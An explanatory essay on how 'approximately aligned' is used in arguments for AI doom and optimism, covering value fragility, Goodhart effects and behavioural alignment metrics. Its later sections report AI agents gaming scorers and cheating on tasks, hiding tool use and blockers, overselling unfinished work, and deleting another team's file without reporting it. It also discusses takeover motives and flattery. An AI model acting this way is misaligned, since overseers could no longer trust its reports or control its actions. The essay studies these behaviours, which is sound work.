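# What "approximately aligned" means in arguments for AI doom and AI optimism

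## What "approximately aligned" means and what the arguments need it to mean

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals people want them to pursue. Developers train a modern system by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs score well on many examples and tasks. Whatever goals the system has result from this training, rather than being written in directly. Hardly anyone expects those goals to match the intended ones perfectly, so people describe systems as "approximately", "mostly" or "basically" aligned, and they disagree sharply about whether approximate alignment is good enough.

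In short, pessimists argue that training will leave an AI's goals slightly wrong, and that a very powerful AI with slightly wrong goals would ruin the future. Optimists argue that training already gets AI goals roughly right, and that an AI with roughly right goals will treat people well. "Slightly wrong" and "roughly right" could both accurately describe the same AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the pessimistic case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the book's online supplement, they imagine a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) that has every human value except a liking for novelty. It would fill the future with one "best" day, repeated forever. They don't expect this to happen, since engineers who could get everything else right could probably also keep the AI from acting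 until its values were complete. They use the example to argue that when an AI lacks one value out of many, people can lose far more than a small share of what they care about.

On the other side, Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues from the behavior of current chatbots in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025). He finds them "really nice and somewhat naive", sees them get better at following developers' intentions as training goes on, and concludes that existing tools will probably suffice. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that he quit his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. Many people who have never read a paper on alignment reason similarly. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the host suggested to Soares that ChatGPT and Claude "kind of do roughly what you want" nearly all the time, and asked why that shouldn't give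 us hope.

### Two goals to compare

Both arguments compare an intended goal with a learned goal. The intended goal is what the developers, or humanity, want the AI to pursue, whether or not anyone has written it down. The learned goal is what the trained AI actually pursues, to the extent that it pursues anything consistently, which present systems may not.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a small experiment in which an AI agent behaved as intended in training but apparently learned a different goal. Researchers trained the agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still navigated the level well, but it ignored the coin and went to the old spot. The intended goal was to get the coin, and the learned goal was apparently to reach that location. Both goals called for the same moves as long as the coin stayed put, so watching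 the agent in training could not have shown which one it had. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this situation goal-environment ambiguity. It can lead to goal misgeneralisation, which *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as competent pursuit of an unintended goal on inputs unlike those in training.

Familiar inputs are situations like those in training and testing. For the coin agent, they are levels with the coin in its usual place. Much of the disagreement about approximate alignment is over how much we can infer from good behavior on familiar inputs.

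*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced ML Systems*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, gives "approximately aligned" a technical definition. It considers trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve some objective, and calls such a model pseudo-aligned if it appears aligned on the training data but does not stay aligned across other kinds of data. An approximately aligned model is a pseudo-aligned one whose objective is approximately the same as the training objective. The term therefore describes a way of falling short, whereas a satisfied user who calls a chatbot "basically aligned" means it as praise. The definition also compares the model's objective with the training objective, which may itself be a poor stand-in for what people want. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing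 evaluators without making the answers more correct. Applying the definition also requires some way to measure how close two objectives are.

### How the word "close" can shift

Texas State University's *Equivocation* describes equivocation as the fault of giving a key term one meaning in one part of an argument and a different meaning in another. The textbook chapter *Clarifying Arguments* gives an example. A university announced that its libraries had grown by 25 percent in four years, from 4,000,000 volumes to 5,000,000. Someone then overheard a library worker say that the staff had begun counting free government publications for the first time. If so, both figures can be honest and the 25 percent still doesn't follow, because "volumes" covered more in the second count. If "volumes" includes government publications in both years, the 25 percent follows, but the figure of 4,000,000 is too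 low.

"Close" can shift in the same way. Stripped down, the optimists and the pessimists share one form of argument:

1. Training yields a learned goal that is this close to the intended goal, and no closer.
2. A learned goal that is this close, and no closer, yields good outcomes (says the optimist) or catastrophic ones (says the pessimist).
3. So training yields good, or catastrophic, outcomes.

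The conclusion follows if "this close" refers to one measure of closeness throughout. A measure of closeness is a rule for judging how far a learned goal is from the intended one, and it must specify the inputs on which to compare them. Suppose the evidence for step 1 is the share of test conversations in which a model behaved well, but step 2 is plausible only if closeness is measured by what the world would look like after the AI had pursued its goal as hard as it could. Then the argument is missing a premise linking the two measures. The optimist needs the premise that a small distance on the test conversations guarantees a small distance in the resulting world, while the pessimist needs the premise that any error remaining on the tests will lead to a large error in the world. Both premises could be false, since test conversations might be weak evidence about the second measure in either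 direction.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has since joined the AI company Anthropic, reconstructs the pessimists' argument in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). The first premise is that current techniques will produce AIs whose motivations "aren't exactly right". The second is that what such AIs most want is a world that is basically valueless to humans. The third is that superintelligent AIs will be in a position to get what they most want. The first premise is almost impossible to deny, since any difference at all makes it true, but the second then has to hold for every difference, however slight.

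Yudkowsky and Soares don't rely on a standard that strict. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that alignment need not be perfect for excellent long-term outcomes, and that a careful designer could in principle build in some tolerance for error. They reject the step from "mostly aligned" to "mostly okay outcomes". They argue in the supplement that an AI that acts nice 95 percent of the time is not thereby 95 percent nice, because alignment is "not a single spectrum". In effect, they accuse the optimists of equivocation. Their point is logically correct, but it shows only that the percentage can't establish that the outcomes would be good, not that they would be bad.

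### Weights, concepts, behavior and outcomes

If alignment is not a single spectrum, we can ask separately how close four things about an AI are to what its developers intended: its weights, its concepts, its behavior and the outcomes it causes.

The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The distance between two sets of weights is easy to compute but is a poor guide to how similar the models' goals are. Someone could reorder the units inside a network, together with their connections, and change almost every number in the list without altering any output. Fine-tuning, a further and usually short round of training on a smaller set of data, often moves the weights only a little. Yet *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews cases in which fine-tuning on one narrow domain left a language model misaligned across many others. Nobody has a set of "intended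 weights" to measure against, either. Weights therefore play little part in either argument, except when someone finds it reassuring that a change to a model was small.

Concepts are a more serious candidate. A goal like "be honest" uses a concept of honesty, and an AI's goal is conceptually close to the intended one if its concepts sort cases nearly as human concepts do. Carlsmith points out that language models learn from vast amounts of human writing early in training, so they need some grasp of what helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty mean well before developers start shaping their conduct. He thinks this makes it more likely that human concepts will structure their motivations. But, as he also notes, a model can have a concept of honesty without being motivated by it. Finding the concept in a model therefore doesn't show that the model's goal uses it.

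Behavior is what researchers can measure most directly. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike of Anthropic describes what he considers the best available method. An auditing model receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to get the tested model to misbehave. A separate model then judges the transcript. By this measure, Anthropic's Claude models improved a great deal over six months in 2025. Leike calls the measure very imperfect and still considers aligning a superintelligence an unsolved problem.

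Whether a model behaves nearly as intended also depends on the inputs, so the claim is incomplete until someone specifies which inputs it covers. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research describes giving Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 long, difficult tasks whose results were hard to check. The models often oversold their work and claimed to have finished when they had not, and they quite commonly cheated on the hardest tasks. Greenblatt says his usage is far from typical and thinks this explains part, but not all, of the gap between his experience and Anthropic's own reports.

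Outcomes are the states of the world that result when the AI pursues its goal. A learned goal is close in this sense if the resulting world is nearly as good, judged by the intended goal, as the best world within reach. This measure also depends on facts other than the goal, including which actions or world states the AI can bring about (its reachable options) and how hard it searches among them. Strong optimization is a search over many reachable options for the one that scores highest on a goal. Value fragility is the claim that slightly different values lead to very different outcomes under such a search. Boaz Barak makes both kinds of judgment in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026). He writes that more capable models are also more aligned "across multiple measures", but that the improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes that come with their capabilities.

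### A thousand familiar options and one unfamiliar one

A small invented example makes the difference between behavior and outcomes exact. An AI chooses among options. Each option has a score from 0 to 1 under the intended goal, where 1 is the best possible. The AI can't see those scores, but it has learned its own, and it picks the reachable option with the highest learned score.

| Option | Intended score | Learned score |
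|---|---|---|
| Best familiar option | 1 | between 0.99 and 1.01 |
| The other 999 familiar options | between 0 and 1 | within 0.01 of the intended score |
| One unfamiliar option | 0 | 1.5 |

Developers who test the AI on all 1,000 familiar options will find no error larger than 0.01. They would be right to say that the learned goal is very close to the intended one, as measured by behavior on familiar inputs.

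Suppose the AI can choose only among the familiar options, where its learned scores are off by at most 0.01. The best option has a learned score of at least 0.99, so the option the AI picks must too. That option is therefore worth at least 0.98 by the intended goal, at most 0.02 less than a perfect choice. Someone who called this AI approximately aligned and expected approximately good results would get them.

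Then the unfamiliar option becomes available. No familiar option has a learned score above 1.01, so the AI picks the unfamiliar one, which scores 1.5, and the result is worth 0. The loss rises from at most 0.02 to 1, which is all the value available, even though the learned goal has not changed.

The average error would not have revealed the problem. It is still below 0.012 across all 1,001 options, and the AI scores more than 99.9 percent of them almost perfectly. The more options the AI examines, the more likely it is to choose the bad one. If it examines ten drawn at random and takes the one with the highest learned score, it has about a 1 percent chance of choosing the bad option. That chance rises to about 50 percent if the AI examines 500 options, and to 100 percent if it examines all of them.

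The same example shows that an inexact goal is not enough for catastrophe. If the unfamiliar option's learned score were 0.01 instead of 1.5, the AI would be only slightly wrong about that option too. The learned goal would still be inexact, but the loss would stay at or below 0.02 whatever options came within reach. The pessimist's argument also requires an option that the AI badly overrates, can reach, and will find in its search, and the small errors on the familiar options are no evidence that there is one.

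Yudkowsky and Soares offer reasons that go beyond inexactness. In the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement, they write that for people to flourish after an AI has reshaped the world, flourishing people have to be part of the AI's "most preferred reachable outcome". They think most of the ways an AI could care a little about humans would fail that test. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they add that an AI that seems friendly in contexts like those of its training will probably not stay friendly once it invents technology and creates new options for itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in Transformer, also expects the range of possible actions to expand "radically" as AI systems go from less powerful than humans to more powerful. But a wider range of options doesn't by itself mean that the AI overrates any of them. That conclusion also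 requires a claim about how learned goals extend to cases unlike those in training.

Garriga-Alonso has his own linking premise. In *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, he considers the objection that today's models behave well only because they are too weak to take over. He replies that their written reasoning is mostly honest and has never shown them scheming to take over the world, and he asks why they would suddenly start. This is better evidence than good behavior alone, because it bears on why the models act as they do, but it still comes from familiar inputs. In the example, an honest account of how the AI ranked the 1,000 familiar options would contain nothing alarming, because the unfamiliar option would not have come up.

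## Closeness measured by outcomes under strong optimization

The thousand-option example ended badly because the AI gave a high score to one worthless option that the tests never covered. Pessimists think a superintelligence would almost certainly find options like that. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The more capable an AI is, the more options it can think of and carry out.
2. Many of the new options are unlike anything in its training.
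3. Training never corrected the AI's scores for those options, so some of the scores will be badly wrong.
4. The AI takes the option with the highest score, and a badly overrated option can easily outscore one that is really good.

In this argument, closeness depends on outcomes. Regret is how much worse the resulting world is, judged by the intended goal, than the best world the AI could have reached. In the example, regret rose from at most 0.02 to 1.

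Some critics, including Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, doubt that useful AIs will search for a single best option. For AIs that do, most of the dispute is about step 3, specifically how wrong the scores will be and on which options.

### One missing value

Yudkowsky gave the best-known statement of the worry in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He claims the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals" shapes it. He would be happy with a future that doesn't look human, such as a galactic civilization of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't understand. But he thinks nothing so valuable will come about unless something that values it works to create it.

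The endlessly repeated "best" day in the book's supplement comes from this essay, where the missing value is boredom. Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent system need not come to dislike repetition, even though trying new things is how one learns. He says most goals call for only limited exploration, after which an AI does best by repeating the best option it has found, whereas people want some novelty for its own sake.

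He also imagines a mind with every human value except the value of subjective experience. It makes real discoveries but can't enjoy them, because it isn't conscious. He admits that he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible. Another mind cares about pleasant feelings but not about whether they match anything real. It spends its time feeling that it has found the perfect lover or helped a friend, without having done either.

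Yudkowsky concludes that losing any one of several dimensions of human value would leave the future worthless, though this isn't true of every dimension. In a related essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, he puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of the list, and says that if an alien species had evolved just these few things, "we might even want to be friends".

These thought experiments make it plausible that a goal can match human values in nearly every respect and still lead to terrible outcomes when an AI strongly optimizes it. They give no reason to think that training would produce such a goal.

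### Extremal Goodhart

A more general argument starts from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim for it. In the variant called extremal Goodhart, a proxy tracks a goal in ordinary cases but not at the proxy's extreme values.

In his 2024 essay *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith calls the literature on this variant the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for fragile value. His sketch of the argument starts from a learned goal similar enough to the intended one that their scores are correlated over a limited set of options. Extreme optimization searches a far larger set, in which the scores are no longer correlated. We should therefore expect the option with the top learned score to be worth about as much as one picked at random, and a random arrangement of the matter in the universe is worth next to nothing to us.

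Carlsmith acknowledges that the argument needs a better account of when and why the scores diverge. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose one option in 1,000 is worth 1 and all the others are worth 0. The AI scores every option correctly, except that it gives 5 extra points to one option in 100,000, regardless of its worth.

| Options searched | Chance that the chosen option is worth 1 |
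|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 90 percent |
| 1 million | about 1 percent |
| 1 billion | nearly 100 percent |

Among 10,000 options, the AI will probably find several good ones and no overrated ones. Among 1 million, the case Carlsmith describes, it will find about ten overrated options and pick one of those, which is no more likely to be good than any other option. But among 1 billion, it will find about ten that are both overrated and good. These score 6, so the AI picks one of them and the outcome is good again.

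The recovery happens only because no error is larger than 5 points. If longer searches kept finding larger errors, the AI would continue to choose options because of their errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes mathematical results consistent with this. When extreme real values are more common than extreme errors, optimizing a proxy stays useful. As extreme errors become relatively more common, optimizing it becomes useless and eventually harmful. The proofs cover specific families of probability distributions, and it's unclear which, if any, describe the errors in a trained AI's goals. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that a correlation in ordinary cases doesn't establish that maximizing the proxy maximizes the target, but that this doesn't mean every proxy becomes harmful.

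### Squirrels, sugar and flattery

Yudkowsky and Soares expect large errors because of how training produces goals. *IABIED Book Review* quotes their 2025 book as saying that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained".

Their main comparison is with evolution. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from the book's online supplement, explains that squirrels hoard nuts without knowing why. The instinct kept their ancestors alive through the winter, and it was far easier for natural selection to produce than a brain that plans ahead. Human ancestors also had to eat long before anyone understood nutrition, and they evolved a taste for things like sugar. Sweet food in their environment was nourishing, which helped them have children. Then people invented new foods, and now the tastiest things are bad for them. The review adds that people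 enjoy sucralose, which is sweet but has no calories, and use contraception when they have sex.

Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's numbers during training, also favors whatever mechanism most easily improves behavior right away. They suspect it has already given chatbots something like a drive to flatter users. A model that helps people and a model that gets people to say it helped would have earned much the same ratings in training. But when a user is at risk of psychosis, the second model keeps flattering them.

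The comparison is good evidence that trained drives can diverge from their target as new options appear, but weaker evidence about how far they will diverge. Junk food and contraception haven't made people indifferent to health or children, and the supplement acknowledges that knowing about nutrition sometimes changes what people eat. Yudkowsky and Soares may be right that the result would be much worse with a superintelligence because it would have far more options than people have had, but human history can't confirm this.

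### A theorem about what a goal leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which omitting something from a goal is as bad as pessimists fear. In its model, the world has several attributes that people want more of, but a robot's goal includes only some of them. The attributes draw on limited resources, so past some point the robot can increase one only by reducing another. The robot keeps raising its score on the goal as far as possible.

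Their example is a system that recommends online content. Four attributes matter: ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The real value is their sum. Attention and screen space are limited, which the model represents by requiring that the squares of the four attributes add up to no more than 100. The system's goal counts only ad revenue and engagement quality, because the designers find those easier to measure. Suppose that it starts in a state with little revenue and engagement but plenty of diversity and well-being:

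| Stage | Ad revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | System's score | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The real value rises at first, peaks midway, and then falls with every further gain in the system's score. In the last step, the system raises its score by 1 percent and eliminates all the remaining diversity and well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall whichever two attributes they put in the goal.

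The final value is still 71 percent of the best possible, which is not catastrophic. The losses stop there because, in this example, pushing an attribute below zero would use capacity rather than free it.

The theorem that losses can be unlimited assumes that lowering any attribute always frees resources for the others, and that no attribute can rise or fall without limit while total value stays above a fixed level. Under these assumptions, the robot will eventually reduce total value to or below any given level, however low, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

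The theorem's assumptions only partly fit a superintelligence. Land, energy and matter are limited, and people can't live without a fair amount of each, so an AI whose goal left people out could gain a lot at their expense. But the theorem also assumes that lowering any attribute frees resources, which won't be true of everything people care about. If the AI gains nothing by reducing an omitted attribute, the theorem gives no reason to think it would reduce it.

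The theorem also covers only goals that omit an attribute entirely. Suppose instead that the recommendation system counts diversity and well-being, but gives them too little weight:

| Weight on diversity and well-being | Real value at the end |
|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 20 |
| 0.9 | 19.97 |
| 0.5 | 18.97 |
| 0.1 | 15.48 |
| 0 | 14.14 |

Here the system optimizes just as hard as before, yet underweighting half of what matters by 10 percent costs almost nothing.

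### What counts as slightly different

Grace makes a similar objection to *Value is Fragile*. Its example of leaving out boredom altogether shows that value doesn't survive losing a whole component, which Grace considers a strange thing to call fragility. An AI that learns from a lot of data would be more likely to get every component slightly wrong than to omit one, just as image models almost never draw a face without a nose. Grace also doesn't know how to describe a goal that is very close to human values and yet disastrous, and asks whether it would be a disaster if an AI valued satisfaction a bit too much relative to joy.

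The table supports Grace on errors of weight, but Yudkowsky has also claimed that value is fragile to errors in how a value is defined. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, he imagines a "1000-byte exact specification of worthwhile happiness" and says that the value an AI creates from it falls off rapidly as the specification mutates. If a mutation makes the definition of happiness also cover some mindless process that takes fewer resources to produce than happy people, the AI will produce that process instead. Grace's objection therefore succeeds against the standard examples. Whether it also succeeds against the general claim depends on whether the concepts that AIs learn contain errors like this.

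In these arguments, "slightly different" refers to how the goals are described, such as a long list with one component missing or a thousand bytes with a few changed. "Catastrophic" refers to the world that results. The fragility claim is therefore that goals can be close in description but far apart in outcome. The reverse can also happen. If someone doubled every score an AI gives, every number would change but the AI would still make the same choices. Closeness of description also depends on the language used. Deleting boredom is a tiny edit in English, which has a word for it, but a large edit to a description of everything in the brain that makes people bored.

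Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, measure closeness by how many bits of information an AI's goal carries about what its designer wants, which doesn't depend on how the goal is worded. They define a catastrophe as a result below some threshold between two baselines. The first is the best an AI could do if it knew nothing about the world or the designer's wishes. A robot with an untrained network, for example, would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the result when a highly capable AI optimizes an arbitrary goal. They expect this to be far worse, because nearly all outcomes in the cases they have in mind are close to worthless.

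They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI with a fixed goal about outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless its goal carries an impractically large amount of information. Limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable results. One of their assumptions is that, apart from what the designer wants, the goal carries no information about the AI's environment. The designer therefore can't look at the options the AI has and correct only the scores the goal gives those options. A designer who could do so might need far less information.

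### When fragility fails, and what it has to do with takeover

In 2024, Carlsmith defined value fragility more carefully, as the claim that if two value systems differ even slightly, a future optimized intensely for one will be quite low in value according to the other. He treats this as an open question and mentions several exceptions.

Some values are easy to satisfy. If someone wants at least one paperclip to exist, a universe full of paperclips is perfect by their standards. Other values include care for what others value, and an AI with such values that needed few resources for its own purposes could satisfy many human wishes while giving up little. Some values are mainly about avoiding harm. Most ways of arranging the universe contain no suffering, so a person who cared only about preventing suffering might be fairly content with a universe of paperclips, staples or rocks.

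Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a little care for humans would be enough for a good outcome, because there are so many ways to care. In the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement, they imagine an AI that grants every wish, including somebody's wish for humanity's destruction. Another AI holds humanity to the values of the 2020s forever, and a third counts nearly all life forms equally and builds a paradise for nematodes. These futures aren't equally bad, since people stuck with the values of the 2020s would still be alive, and many of them might be happy.

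Whether such a future counts as a catastrophe depends on what it is compared with. Yudkowsky and Soares write that keeping only a billionth of the universe for human purposes would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale, even if the people in it were happy. They are right if the outcome is judged by regret, which compares it with the best world the AI could have brought about. But someone who compares it with life today might consider the same future a success. Marklund and colleagues' definition of catastrophe is closer to this second comparison.

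Carlsmith also separates what an AI would do after taking over the world from whether it would try. Value fragility mainly helps answer the first question. If taking over were extremely easy, an AI might try even if neither its values nor ours were fragile. For example, if a world run by humans would give the AI 99 percent of what it wants, it could still take over for the last 1 percent, as long as it had a way of doing so that it didn't object to. If an attempt might fail, the fragility of the AI's own values matters, because a future that people optimized for human values could be nearly worthless to the AI. It would then have much more to gain from a risky attempt.

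Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks that slight misalignment is far too weak to support such a story. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, he says, but the argument for catastrophe needs an AI that cares far too little about people losing control, or values something else so highly that it outweighs their loss. This is compatible with Carlsmith's point about the last 1 percent, because that point applies only if the AI doesn't strongly object to taking over, and an AI whose only fault was overvaluing green tea presumably would object.

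Carlsmith also worries that the argument from extremal Goodhart sets no lower limit on the differences it applies to, so it seems to apply between people too. Some of his friends think it would be fine to repeat a perfect experience forever, or to live in an experience machine. A future optimized for their values would be worthless by the standard of *Value is Fragile*. Carlsmith quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a stretch of track and then split, because the systems give the same answers in everyday cases and wildly different ones in extreme cases.

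Carlsmith thinks that even with total power over the future, a great many people would make it far better than a paperclip maximizer would. If he is right, then either human values are closer to each other than they look, or optimizing slightly wrong values is often less disastrous than the argument implies.

### How much error Yudkowsky would accept

Yudkowsky doesn't demand that an AI's values be perfect. In a footnote to the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement, he and Soares write that developers could, in theory, build an AI that understands what people mean and is motivated to do it, without having to identify every human desire and give it exactly the right weight. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it even more important in practice that an AI lets people correct their mistakes.

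But they insist that the AI would need the right notion of "humanity" and the right notion of what humanity is trying to do, and they think current training methods are too crude to instill either. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* says that a superintelligence could possibly value everything people need to flourish, and value it "just right", but that the space of other possibilities is enormous. They think barely missing this target would probably be catastrophic.

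### When closer is worse

In the recommendation example, things turned out better the more weight the system gave to diversity and well-being. But Brian Tomasik, who runs the website Reducing Suffering, describes cases where getting closer to the target makes things worse.

In a scenario called SignFlip, an AI contains a perfect description of human values and has instructions to maximize them. Then a cosmic ray flips a sign, and the AI minimizes them instead. Although its goal differs from the intended one by only that sign, the AI creates the worst world it can, which is far worse for people than what an AI that only wanted paperclips would create. The more accurately people described their values, the worse that world would be.

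Tomasik calls SignFlip a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic, since error-correcting memory and simple checks could catch such a fault. But he points to a similar real mistake from 2016, when an aide to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the campaign's IT staff about a suspicious email. One of them meant to reply that it was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate". Hackers then got into Podesta's account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

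In another of Tomasik's scenarios, people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and it creates vast numbers of minds with severe depression or anxiety. He expects much less suffering here than in SignFlip, because the AI isn't trying to cause any. A paperclip maximizer, though, would have no reason to create those minds.

He isn't sure that near misses are worse overall. An AI that is almost right might prevent the most extreme agony, whereas a paperclip maximizer might simulate suffering creatures if that helped its work. But he thinks the risk from near misses rises and then falls as alignment improves, because an AI with no connection to human values can't come close to matching them, and a perfectly aligned AI matches them exactly. Whether a bit more alignment research raises or lowers this risk depends on which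 side of the peak we are on.

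## Closeness measured by behavior on familiar inputs

Nobody can yet measure how good a world an AI would make if it had the power to remake one. But anyone can watch what today's models do, and most optimism about alignment starts there. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. On most inputs, today's models act as their developers intended.
2. This includes many inputs unlike those in their training.
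3. The best explanation is that the models' goals are roughly the intended ones.
4. So the models will mostly act as intended in future situations too.

Step 2 is a reply to the objection that language models may have learned only behavior that works on familiar inputs, like the agent that ignored the moved coin. If so, they should fail whenever a user asks for something new. Users make new requests all the time, and the models mostly handle them.

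### The inference in its holders' words

In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that developers have far better tools for shaping an AI than people have for shaping one another, since developers can read and adjust every number in a network. Steven Byrnes, a much more pessimistic alignment researcher, reports in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023) that they put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1 percent, "a tail risk worth considering". On their view, a well-behaved chatbot is a sign that developers' tools work. But the chatbots of 2023 mostly answered questions and had few chances to do anything drastic.

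Carlsmith made a more cautious version of the inference in 2025. He thinks developers have created dispositions to behave well that carry over "fairly (though of course, not perfectly) well" from the training data to inputs that are at least somewhat new. He takes some comfort from this, though he considers casual comfort premature.

Companies now make the inference when they sell their models. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), calls the model the company's most aligned and invites customers to delegate tasks "with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), Faisal reports that Zico Kolter, a co-founder of the AI safety company Gray Swan, wants to know that there is "reasonable alignment in there by default". Both statements are about something behind the behavior that the tests are supposed to reveal.

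### From test runs to a failure rate

To measure behavioral closeness, testers choose some inputs, let the model act on them, grade what it did and report how often it failed. If the model fails in a share *f*₁ of its runs in one scenario, *f*₂ in the next and so on, the overall figure is

failure rate = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ

where the weights *w* add up to 1 and reflect how much each scenario counts. The same model can get a very different rate if the testers change the scenarios, the weights or the grading.

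Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. (An agent is a model that uses tools and carries out many steps on its own.) Gray Swan calculates the share of runs in which the agent cheated in each of 25 scenarios, then averages those shares. Faisal adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent assigned to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

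| Model | Mean cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have the same mean score, 4 percent, as a model that cheated in 4 percent of runs in every scenario. The difference matters to anyone deciding what to delegate to these models, but the mean doesn't show it. The figures are also uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 percent too, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

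One OpenAI test checks whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, did so 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 0 percent. Another test uses business tasks where a model might delete data or expose confidential information. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra produced unintended outcomes 89 percent less often than GPT-5.6 Sol on these tasks. That could mean a fall from 50 percent to 5.5 percent or from 1 percent to 0.11 percent, which would require very different amounts of supervision.

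OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that they scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, though, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce it. So the model with the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table was less forthcoming than its predecessor about obstacles to its work.

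### The wording of the task

Small changes to an input can move a failure rate from 100% to zero. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told GPT-6 Astra that a test would measure "your ability to play chess" against the best chess programs. The model used a chess engine in all 20 runs and never disclosed this in its final output. It won 19 games and drew one. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" that called for relying on one's own reasoning. In five further runs the model never used the engine, and it lost.

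Whether the model cheated in the first 20 runs depends on whether a model's ability includes its tools. Hoang thinks it is reasonable to include them, especially for a model trained to use them. The model's failure to mention the engine is harder to excuse, but a grader who looked only at the moves would not have counted that omission.

Explicit rules don't always help this much. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three different prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary prompt, 37.1 percent of the successful runs involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Forbidding specific kinds of cheating and threatening automatic failure cut the models' tendency to cheat from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more often when given a prompt against cheating.

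An earlier audit by NIST, the American standards agency, had found cheating in only 0.3 percent of logs from the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. NIST's percentage is of all logs, while Kouremetis counted only successful runs. But the models succeeded in 41.5 percent of runs, so successes by cheating made up about 15 percent of all runs, still about 50 times NIST's figure. Automated grading may also miss cases of cheating. The British government's AI Security Institute, UK AISI, uses a language model to look for cheating in its own tests and treats the rates it finds as lower bounds.

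Test results can also make models look worse than they are in ordinary use. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they relaxed some safeguards and mostly used edge cases. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic wanted to know which harmful actions the models might try, rather than how often they would have the opportunity. A high failure rate in such a test poorly predicts what a typical customer will see.

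### What an average can hide

Suppose a model does something disastrous in one task out of 100,000. A developer who tests it on 1,000 typical tasks has a 99 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then give it 10 million tasks a day, it will cause about 100 disasters a day. As a rule of thumb, *n* test runs without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in a million therefore takes about 3 million runs without a failure, and those runs have to resemble the tasks that matter.

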